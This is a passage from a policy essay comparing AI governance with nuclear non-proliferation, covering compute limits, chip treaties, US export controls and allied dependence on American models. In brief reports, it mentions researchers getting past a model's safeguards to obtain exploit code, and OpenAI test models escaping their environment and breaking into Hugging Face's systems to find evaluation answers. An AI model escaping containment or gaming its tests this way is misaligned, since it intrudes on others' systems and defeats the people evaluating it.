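However, this leverage works only at the frontier. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling threefold a year, a model that takes 58,000 chips today will take about 2,100 of the same chips in three years. They would draw around 5 megawatts, too little to stand out among ordinary data centres. The IAEA has not had this problem with its 8-kilogram figure for plutonium. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that experts regularly revise the compute limit,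 using tests to show when developers can get the same performance with less compute. That would keep the limit meaningful, but each reduction would subject more companies to it.

Sastry and colleagues find the comparison encouraging on the whole, but they note another difference. Uranium is the material that an enrichment plant processes, whereas a chip does the processing. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, and a data centre like an enrichment plant. If so, the counterpart of enriched uranium is the finished model, which, unlike uranium, can be copied. Sastry and colleagues accept that published model weights have no nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on chips. They suggest that such controls may do more to delay the spread of a capability than to prevent it, and that society should use the time to prepare.

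### Three plans for an international agreement

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement borrows from Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to a country without IAEA safeguards. Its members would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to any country that did not meet the standards of a new International AI Agency. He would introduce it in four phases:

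1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and companies report every transfer to a registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start with.
2. The registry becomes a chain of custody. If a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder is responsible, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers add security features to new chips, such as a way to verify where a chip is or a limit on how it connects to others.
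4. Members withhold the chips from countries outside the agency.

An auditor can detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. If a fraction f of registered chips is missing and the auditor asks to see n registered chips chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 5 per cent missing, 100 checks would almost certainly reveal it. With 1 per cent missing, 300 checks would give a 95 per cent chance. The method fails only for chips that were never registered, such as those Huawei makes for Chinese customers.

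Under this plan, exporting countries give up some sales, and importing countries must regulate frontier AI. National regulators and the new agency check compliance. Belfield expects American allies to join and China to stay out. He concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and that big importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it, as many countries resent the NPT.

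In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes giving the importers more in return. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and jointly keep non-members from undercutting the arrangement. The countries that gain most from AI would have to pay for the sharing, which could be cheap access to models, chips for running them, or cash.

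O'Keefe doesn't think governments would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. Members would instead agree on standards and write them into their own laws. Experts from a central organisation would carry out inspections, members would review each other, and powerful members would also use their intelligence services. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to chips and frontier models.

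Sharing chips under this plan is risky because a country could accept them and then leave. Similarly, Canada gave India a research reactor for peaceful purposes and the United States supplied heavy water for it, but India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. O'Keefe sees the danger and wants forms of sharing that remain safe if a member defects. Access to a model on someone else's servers would meet that condition, but only because the provider can switch it off, which many countries already worry about.

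The third plan requires the least of the great powers. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) calls it "NPT+". A few countries would form a club that develops the most advanced AI and agrees on norms for using it. All other countries would give up developing it and receive economic benefits, including access to the club's models over the internet. Members would check on outsiders mainly by tracking goods that cross borders, and would not have to open their own laboratories to inspection.

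Such arrangements tend to weaken because countries outside the club want the technology and companies inside it want to sell to them. After the Cold War, Western governments replaced CoCom, their strict system for keeping technology from the Soviet bloc, with the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement. Great powers also tend to make exceptions for their friends. An NPT+ would work well only if outsiders could enjoy AI's benefits without its riskiest inputs. Members' incentive to take risks would also have to level off eventually, as it did for nuclear states once they could be sure of retaliating. If each improvement in AI makes the next one more tempting, even a small club might still cause a disaster.

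The plans depend on different assumptions about China. Belfield's agreement relies on American allies' control of the chip supply, and would lose its power if Huawei could export good chips in large numbers. O'Keefe's plan has the same weakness, although he leaves open whether China might join. NPT+ could survive a strong Chinese chip industry, but Beijing and Washington would have to work together to deny AI to third countries, and neither has shown much interest in that. For the next few years, Belfield's first two phases look the most practical because only a few companies and governments would need to cooperate.

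### American export controls since 2022

The United States already restricts chip exports on its own authority. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, issues the rules, which have changed direction several times.

The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that were both very fast and well connected to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. In October 2023 BIS restricted those as well. Nvidia then designed the H20. It has only about 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed, but its fast memory makes it well suited to running models. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

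President Joe Biden's administration tried to extend the controls to most of the world with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have let close allies buy chips freely and capped sales to most other countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. That month the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for keeping some version of the rule's country tiers, with better treatment for partners such as India, Israel and Poland and more action against smuggling.

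#### The H200

In December 2025 President Donald Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20. The formal rule, issued in January 2026, limited shipments to half the number sold to American customers, required the chips to be tested in the United States and put a 25 per cent tariff on them as they passed through the country, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

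HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) reports that BIS had licensed 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for China by 11 May 2026, about a quarter of the number companies had requested. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so delivering all the licensed chips would have increased China's stock of 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents by roughly 30 to 45 per cent.

In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a very small quantity of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Much of the resistance to the imports came from Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to use Chinese processors. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, though several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

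Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, so the figure probably excludes most of the chips in Hong Kong. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company said on 17 November it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. By then the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chip.

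The licensing seems to have been careless in places. The New York Times visited the address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, and found an empty building, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. Two analysts suspected New Matrix was a front for companies linked to a restricted investment firm. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to its article *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

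#### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could often rent one in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November changed this. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

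A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China or another restricted country. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. In 100 days, 750 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ useful operations, less than half the number used to train Apertus. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips abroad to adapt a model or train a modest one, but the threshold is about half a per cent of the frontier cluster in the example.

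Spreading a training run over several sites would not get around the rule, which adds up the capacity of linked data centres. The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to restricted companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that it covers customers who train or provide models for a restricted company. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences because BIS sees a risk of diversion there, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for many American-owned recipients. The same rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

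It is too early to know how well this will work. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority to regulate a service that foreign companies provide, since the bureau had supported a bill that would grant that authority. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Beijing promised unspecified countermeasures.

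#### Smuggling

Chip smuggling now looks larger than it did in September 2024, when Belfield wrote and most assessments considered it fairly small. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

Epoch AI's median estimate equals four and a half of the frontier clusters in the example, each equivalent to 146,000 H100s, and its full range runs from two to eleven. If one cluster is treated as the equivalent of a significant quantity, these amounts are far larger than the known seizures of nuclear material. Those seizures have mostly involved grams since the early 1990s. One of the largest, in Prague in 1994, was 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, about a tenth of a significant quantity. Undetected thefts may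 have been larger, but no country is known to have built a bomb from material bought on the black market.

#### The effect on China

Chinese developers feel the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. It is harder to say how far the controls have set Chinese models back, because Chinese companies also have less revenue to spend on compute.

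The Institute for Progress estimates cited earlier put the American advantage in compute at sixteenfold and the American lead at 13 months, which distillation roughly halves. If the compute advantage would be only fourfold without the controls, the same formula gives a lead of about six and a half months before distillation and a little over three after it. On those assumptions, the controls account for about three months of the present lag. The effect could be larger, particularly if the controls also slow Chinese companies' experiments, but it would be surprising if it amounted to years.

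The restrictions on chipmaking equipment have probably mattered more than those on chips. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Huawei still produces only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. But the controls have also given Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers and generous state support. China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls are only partly responsible for this. Still, nuclear suppliers had a similar experience with Argentina, which secretly built an enrichment plant after the United States stopped supplying it with enriched uranium.

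AI Frontiers expects Chinese companies to reproduce the restricted technology eventually, and says better methods may make high-end chips less important. Both seem likely in the long run. Delay is still useful if a government takes advantage of the extra time, but a government that can't decide from one year to the next whether to sell the chips isn't getting the full benefit.

### No line between civilian and military AI

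Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that nuclear controls work partly because there is a clear line between peaceful and military programmes. A country can run a power station on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. AI has no such line, because the same system that helps chemists find a drug might help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

The line between civilian and military nuclear work is not sharp, since France and Japan have extracted plutonium for civilian fuel. But nuclear inspectors at least know what to look for, as Robichaud noted. Inspectors of AI would see the same chips, and often the same model, whether the purpose was civilian or military.

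Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that a technology is hard to monitor if its civilian and military uses look alike and both sectors use it widely. An inspector then can't tell which use he is seeing and may discover military secrets while trying to find out. General-purpose models have both properties. Hickey looks for differences between civilian and military uses in a model's inputs, its capabilities, the systems people build around it, and how they deploy those systems. Among the inputs, compute offers the best chance of telling the uses apart, although a cluster for climate modelling could also run war-planning simulations.

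Hickey's remedies include agreed red lines, more information sharing and limits on particular weapons platforms. These could reduce the risk of one army misreading another, but they would not stop a country from training a frontier model.

A limit on large clusters avoids the problem of separating civilian from military uses, much as the IAEA counts a country's plutonium whether or not it is meant for fuel. However, an NPT member can have nearly all the civilian benefits of nuclear power without weapons-grade material, while a country that gives up large clusters also gives up building its own best models for medicine, science and business. It would have to rely on other countries' models, so it would want far more in return than the NPT offers.

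### Private companies and the lack of a catastrophe

Klyman and Piliero's second objection is that governments don't own the technology. In 2023 companies built 51 notable models and governments built two. The companies can afford to search for loopholes in the controls and can find them quickly, as Nvidia did when it redesigned its chips.

Private ownership need not prevent controls, because governments already license private nuclear plants, airlines and drug makers. Belfield thinks international rules could focus on five to ten of the biggest companies. O'Keefe sees an advantage in private development, since a government may find it easier to regulate a company than its own secret programme. The harder problem is political, because a company that earns billions from exports has good reason to lobby against limits on them, and uranium enrichment never had a customer base like Nvidia's.

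Several of the critics whom Hatz reviews argue, like the Foreign Affairs article, that AI has had no disaster like Hiroshima to create agreement about its dangers. But the NPT came more than two decades after Hiroshima. Boudreaux and co-authors, in a study that Hatz summarises, attribute the later success to the superpowers realising that they were vulnerable to each other and that both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. That suggests the United States and China could reach an agreement without a catastrophe if they came to fear the same thing, though nothing suggests that they would do so soon.

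Klyman and Piliero would rather restrain behaviour than contain the technology. The precedents they cite include the American-Soviet agreement on naval incidents and the 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property by hacking. Countries could promise, for example, to warn each other before large training runs or not to use AI in influence operations. Such promises are much easier to negotiate than a chip treaty, but they can be weak. By the end of 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the 2015 pledge. The two approaches are compatible, and Klyman and Piliero accept that restrictions on compute can limit who builds advanced models.

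### Could inspectors check a chip treaty?

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic than most about verification. He studied over 50 years of nuclear arms control and more than a dozen agreements, and considered only rules for AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. According to Hatz's summary, Baker concludes that the difficulties might be reduced to a level nuclear inspectors have handled before, if governments focus on hardware and prepare the methods and institutions in advance.

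Inspectors would have to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. A registry and random checks could track their location. Belfield describes a proposal for monitoring their use, in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns that the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which protects the company's secrets.

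The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed another scheme in 2023. Chips would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a log of the training. An inspector could then repeat small parts of the training to check whether the fingerprints matched. The recorded weights would make it hard for a developer to pass off a huge run as several small ones.

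Nobody has tried either scheme between hostile states. O'Keefe warns that nobody yet knows how well such mechanisms would withstand a well-funded government trying to defeat them. Sastry and colleagues note that even a visit to count chips might reveal sensitive information. Most AI chips now in use were built without any of these features, though they will be too old for frontier training in a few years.

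Emery‑Xu and colleagues doubt that the great powers would accept the inspectors. The IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, and the researchers find no clear case in which major powers gave up developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The researchers may be a little too pessimistic about inspections. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors watched the gate of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years while Soviet inspectors watched one in Utah. But both sides kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, and they agreed to the treaty only after four decades of rivalry.

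Baker's technical case is fairly convincing. If two governments wanted to limit very large training runs, they could probably build a system that would catch most serious cheating at known sites. It would be much less effective against hidden clusters of a few thousand chips, which matter more as training becomes more efficient.

### Can the comparison help without being a template?

Hatz thinks that critics who list the differences between AI and nuclear weapons miss much of the comparison's value. In the 43 works she reviews, the comparison has three uses that don't require the technologies to be very similar. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence theory, which "mutual assured AI malfunction" adapts. It also supplies warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI developers should not postpone safety work in the hope of keeping their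 lead secret. Finally, it widens the range of options people will discuss. Emery‑Xu and colleagues revived the idea of an international monopoly partly because American officials had seriously proposed one for atomic energy in 1946.

The nuclear record can be instructive even where it differs from AI. For example, published model weights have no nuclear equivalent, and this difference shows that governments will need to do more than control chips.

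Hatz's defence of the comparison is a weaker answer to critics of particular proposals. Belfield, O'Keefe and NPT+ go beyond concepts and warnings and propose institutions that would work in roughly the way the nuclear ones do, so the differences matter a great deal to their proposals. Hatz agrees that copying the IAEA directly would be a mistake, so she is closer to the critics on this point than her defence might suggest.

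Her sample also limits what the review can show. She included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and left out those that discuss the comparison but don't examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. Scholars who considered nuclear history useless for AI would seldom have written a paper that qualified. The 43 works show that people can draw several kinds of lessons from nuclear history, but not how often those lessons are right. Counting every difference as a useful warning is also somewhat risky, because then no difference, however large, could count against the comparison.

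## What does a country gain from building its own model rather than using another's?

A country's first nuclear weapon changes its position in the world at once, but its first large language model does not. In an AI Frontiers critique of the nuclear framework, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn call the value of the bomb binary and the value of AI continuous. They cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran's enrichment plants as evidence of how much a single bomb matters. Even an old bomb deters an invader, whereas the worth of an old model, like that of an old aircraft carrier or machine gun, depends on how it performs against newer ones.

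The value of a country's own model depends on what else it could use. In late 2026, it can usually rent a better model from an American company or download a better one from a Chinese company. Building its own mainly gives it a backup in case it loses access to both, along with some skilled engineers and a say in the model's language and values.

Horowitz and Kahn add that open models slightly behind the frontier may be good enough for most business uses and for core military tasks such as intelligence and logistics. If so, they argue, states will have much less reason to stockpile restricted chips. States will also have less reason to train a national model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot lets anyone download, scores far higher on the Artificial Analysis index than France's Mistral Large 4. A French ministry that wanted the most capable AI it could run on its own servers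 would choose the Chinese model, unless it distrusted how Moonshot had trained it.

Nuclear capability, too, is partly a matter of degree. North Korea's first test in 2006 yielded less than a kiloton, and the country needed years more to build missiles that could carry a warhead. An arsenal also deters an enemy only if some of it would survive an attack, and an enemy's large lead in AI might make that less likely.

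### Could a lead in AI be decisive?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how a country far ahead in AI could take away the protection that nuclear weapons give its rivals. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos before they fired, then intercept any missiles that were still launched. Pimpale argues that expense, rather than physical impossibility, has always prevented this.

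Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of countering a weapon with the cost of the weapon itself. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is a losing strategy. If AI did most of the engineering and an interceptor cost only $100,000, a country could afford tens of thousands of them. Pimpale also expects radar satellites to detect submarines by their wakes, and underwater drones to follow the submarines. He thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s.

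These numbers don't quite support the conclusion. In Pimpale's example the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper, but he forecasts a tenfold cut, which would only bring its price level with the missile's. Even a tenfold cut looks hard. Research and administration make up roughly half to 70 per cent of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts he cites, so if AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the cut would have to come from cheaper components and less factory labour.

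The satellites and interceptors would also take years to build. A rival with models six months behind would have much the same engineering help long before most of the hardware was in orbit. Pimpale's scenario therefore needs a far longer lead than anyone has now, or one that keeps growing because AI speeds up AI research.

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites a report that compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. It also cites scholars who disagree, such as Jeffrey Ding. They argue that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread through an economy, and that a state's ability to absorb them often matters more than its ability to invent them. The article also gives reasons to doubt that a government could tell when a rival had built a superintelligence.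 In 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test on paper filters, but no such instrument exists for AI.

Vladimir Putin has taken both positions. In 2017 he said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. At Sberbank's AI conference in November 2026, Pravda.ru (2026) reports, he said that having even the latest AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority, and that a country also had to reorganise its management, industry and public services. He has a reason to say this, because Russia is more than a year behind the leaders, but his view is close to Ding's. He still wanted Russia to have its own models so that nobody abroad could shut everything down, which is an argument for security rather than superiority.

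Neither view gives a country much reason to seek power by building a weaker model. If AI's value is continuous, a national model helps only where it outperforms the best available alternative, and it does harm if officials must use it in place of something better. If a large lead is decisive, coming third offers no protection against the winner. The remaining reason to build one is that a foreign model could suddenly become unavailable, a possibility that became real in June 2026.

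### The June 2026 withdrawal

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are two versions of the same Anthropic model. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the best human specialists, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that would use it to repair their systems, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block it from finding and exploiting flaws.

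Europe had only just gained entry to the programme. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write in *Access is Not Safety* that Anthropic opened it on 2 June to organisations including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. It is unclear how much they could use Mythos, because the European Commission was still negotiating for access a month later.

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Three days later, the US government sent the company an export-control directive. The letter came from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check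 its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The letter did not explain the security concern, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave the background. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Every other model that Anthropic then tried on the same task could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also consider the government's reason overstated. If they are right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese model.

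The export controls were probably not aimed at the allies. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argues in *The Moonshot* (2026) that the administration was worried about cybersecurity at home and used the controls because they were the strongest instrument it had at short notice. He thinks officials did not seriously consider the effect on other countries. This is little reassurance to the allies, because a government that isn't thinking about them is hard to bargain with.

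#### The G7 and the return of the models

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, several delegates talked with American officials, mainly Lutnick, about a possible exemption for "trusted partners", according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The partners could be countries or companies.

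President Emmanuel Macron of France appealed to American self-interest, arguing that nobody would buy American AI that might shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He also called the order "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2026). Aidan Gomez told the meeting that democracies should produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable, and Cohere, the Canadian company he runs, would be one of the candidates to do so.

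On 26 June the US government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5 than the first American organisations, because Anthropic was still working with the government to restore their access.

Anthropic also made concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also stops harmless programming requests more often. According to a letter from Lutnick quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, the company agreed to work with the government on the release of future models and to report malicious activity.

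The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). The Commerce Department can still withdraw access whenever it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

The interruption lasted 19 days, and customers could use Anthropic's older models throughout, so the direct damage was probably modest. The next interruption could be worse for foreigners. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the American law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Once companies have such checks, the US government could cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans, and would face fewer complaints at home.

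#### NATO and Britain

European allies had been asking for Mythos for months when NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it at first. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected the official agenda to barely mention the subject. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that every capability available to an adversary is also available to the allies if they move first. But the allies needed Washington's permission to do that with Mythos.

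Some Europeans would rather have an alternative to Anthropic's Mythos. IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons* cites Helsing, a German defence company that has worked with Mistral on military AI since 2025. Their partnership may help with drones and battlefield software, but Mistral's general models are too far behind to replace Mythos.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models even from Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph.

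Access has widened since then. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* reports that in November OpenAI announced it was giving NATO's communications agency its advanced cybersecurity models, and that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month. This is about a hundredth of what the 100 million users in the earlier serving example would need, so around 460 chips could handle it. NATO's members could easily buy that many chips, but they can't buy the models' weights.

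### Is access to AI like a nuclear umbrella?

More than 30 countries rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, according to *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (Rühle, 2026). Michael Rühle, who spent over three decades on NATO's international staff, thinks people often misunderstand this protection. The United States has refused to rule out a nuclear response to an attack on an ally, but it has never promised to sacrifice New York for Seoul.

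A vague nuclear guarantee may protect allies even if they doubt it, because an attacker who sees a one-in-ten chance of retaliation will probably not attack. A vague promise of AI access doesn't help in the same way, since a bank can't run its fraud checks on a model that the United States only might supply.

The nuclear umbrella also has institutions around it. Some NATO countries host American warheads, train crews to deliver them with their own aircraft, and take part in a Nuclear Planning Group. Only the American president can decide to use the warheads, but ending these arrangements would take time, and the allies would see it happening. AI had no comparable arrangements in June, when one letter ended access the same evening and the allies had no treaty or joint body to appeal to.

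Losing access to another country's model is much less serious than losing an ally's nuclear protection in a war, and it is easier to prepare for. A ministry can practise switching to another model during normal operations, whereas South Korea has no second nuclear protector to turn to if it loses the United States.

#### What leverage does an ally have?

An ally's strongest leverage under the American nuclear umbrella is that it might build its own bomb. West Germany signed the NPT in 1969 on condition that American protection continued. Rühle credits the umbrella, not the treaty, for the number of wealthy states without nuclear weapons. He overstates this, since Sweden and Switzerland gave up the idea of building them without being American allies. But he is right that talk of national bombs in Japan and South Korea has grown along with threats from their neighbours and doubts about American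 protection.

A country gains less leverage by threatening to build its own AI model than by threatening to build a bomb. A South Korean bomb would upset the balance of power in East Asia, so American governments have worked hard to prevent one. A French frontier model would mostly be a nuisance to OpenAI and Anthropic. The threat to buy elsewhere might count for more, as Macron suggested. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Leicht says that open Chinese models are an attractive back-up for some purposes, but that no country, including China, is close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the Trump administration reconsider.

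Allies have leverage over the United States in AI that they lack under its nuclear umbrella. The American nuclear arsenal needs little from them, but American AI depends on Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. A government that controlled one of these could threaten to withhold it.

The suppliers with the most leverage in AI may be the least able to use it, because several of them also depend on American protection. South Korea has a nuclear-armed enemy on its border, and Taiwan fears invasion by China. A South Korean president who threatened to withhold memory chips over access to Claude would have to consider whether Washington might withdraw troops from the country.

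Such threats also work slowly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, those already installed would keep printing chips for some time, while a suspended model stops working immediately. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, needs light sources from California, so the United States could retaliate. Supply-chain leverage is probably much more useful for discouraging a cut-off than for reversing one within days.

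### Building at the frontier, alone or together

The most ambitious response is to build a frontier model that no foreign government can switch off. Leicht accepts the case for this if the best systems give their owners a decisive advantage and if no ally can rely on access to American ones. He has long been sceptical of both premises, but thinks the evidence increasingly supports them. He also admits that readers can take *The Moonshot* either as a plan or as proof that no such plan could work.

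Leicht rules out a purely national effort. By the earlier calculation, even a modest attempt would need about $20 billion of hardware and then two and a half times as much spending each year. Private investors are unlikely to pay, because being second-best at the frontier isn't very profitable. Leicht notes that xAI now rents computing capacity to its rival Anthropic. Governments would have to bear most of the cost, and he thinks none could do so alone. A country that tried would also face American pressure over trade or defence.

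Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. Europe would bring money and industry, Canada would bring researchers, and Canada and Australia both have room for data centres. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts that they would join reliably, because they need American security guarantees. Their absence would be a serious loss, since Britain has the best AI researchers outside the two leading countries and South Korea makes most of the memory.

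The coalition would also be easy to break up. The United States could offer one member large data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. To prevent this, Leicht proposes that members commit most of the money, people and infrastructure in advance. But if frontier spending kept growing at its present rate, a fixed commitment would soon be too small. Governments would then have to renegotiate it every year or so, and members could leave each time.

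Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about a joint project. Without one, they think, a middle power that adopts American or Chinese AI gives the supplier a chance to withhold the best models, steal data or impose bad terms, while one that holds back to avoid this may fall behind economically and militarily. They propose that middle powers pool computing capacity, specialised data and the early stages of training. The partners would then concentrate on research that needs less scale, and on reliable models for industries where mistakes do serious harm.

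The memo cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. CERN shows that governments can share an expensive machine for decades, but it doesn't have to compete for customers. Airbus is the closer comparison, but not an entirely encouraging one, because it started in 1970 and didn't deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. It could take that long because airlines keep buying a good design for decades, whereas the best AI model is ordinary a year later.

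Computing capacity is another problem. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who support a joint project, put Europe's at about a tenth of America's and expect a large gap until at least 2030. New methods of distributed training would let data centres in several countries train the same model, so Europe would not need a single large site. But nobody has yet shown that the most promising of these methods work at the scale of the largest frontier models, and they would not give Europe more chips.

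By a rough estimate, a joint European model might be 12 to 20 months behind Google's. Europe has about 7 per cent of the world's compute, a tenth of America's share, while Google alone owns about 25 per cent. If the joint project obtained a quarter of Europe's chips, Google would have about 14 times as many, and the estimate comes from applying the earlier formula for the lag between developers to that ratio. The lag could be shorter, since Google uses many of its chips to serve customers and the project could copy published methods.

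Even a model only a year behind the frontier would be a poor result while the best open-weight models trail it by roughly three to eight months. Members would have spent tens of billions of dollars on a model weaker than one they could download. The project makes sense mainly if they expect open-weight models to stop being available or don't trust them.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey give safety as a further reason. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to their evaluation. A customer has no say in how a developer trains or tests such models, but a member of a joint project would. They concede that a partnership would not automatically be more careful. It would also do nothing directly to make American models safer, and its members would keep using those models if they were better. The partnership's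 staff might at least give their governments independent advice on what frontier models can do.

### Keeping a spare

A cheaper policy is to use foreign models in normal times and be ready to replace them. Ward-Jackson and McBride call this "AI latency", after nuclear latency, in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, published in May 2026, a month before the American order. Their nuclear example is Japan, which has a large civilian nuclear industry and a stock of separated plutonium but no weapons.

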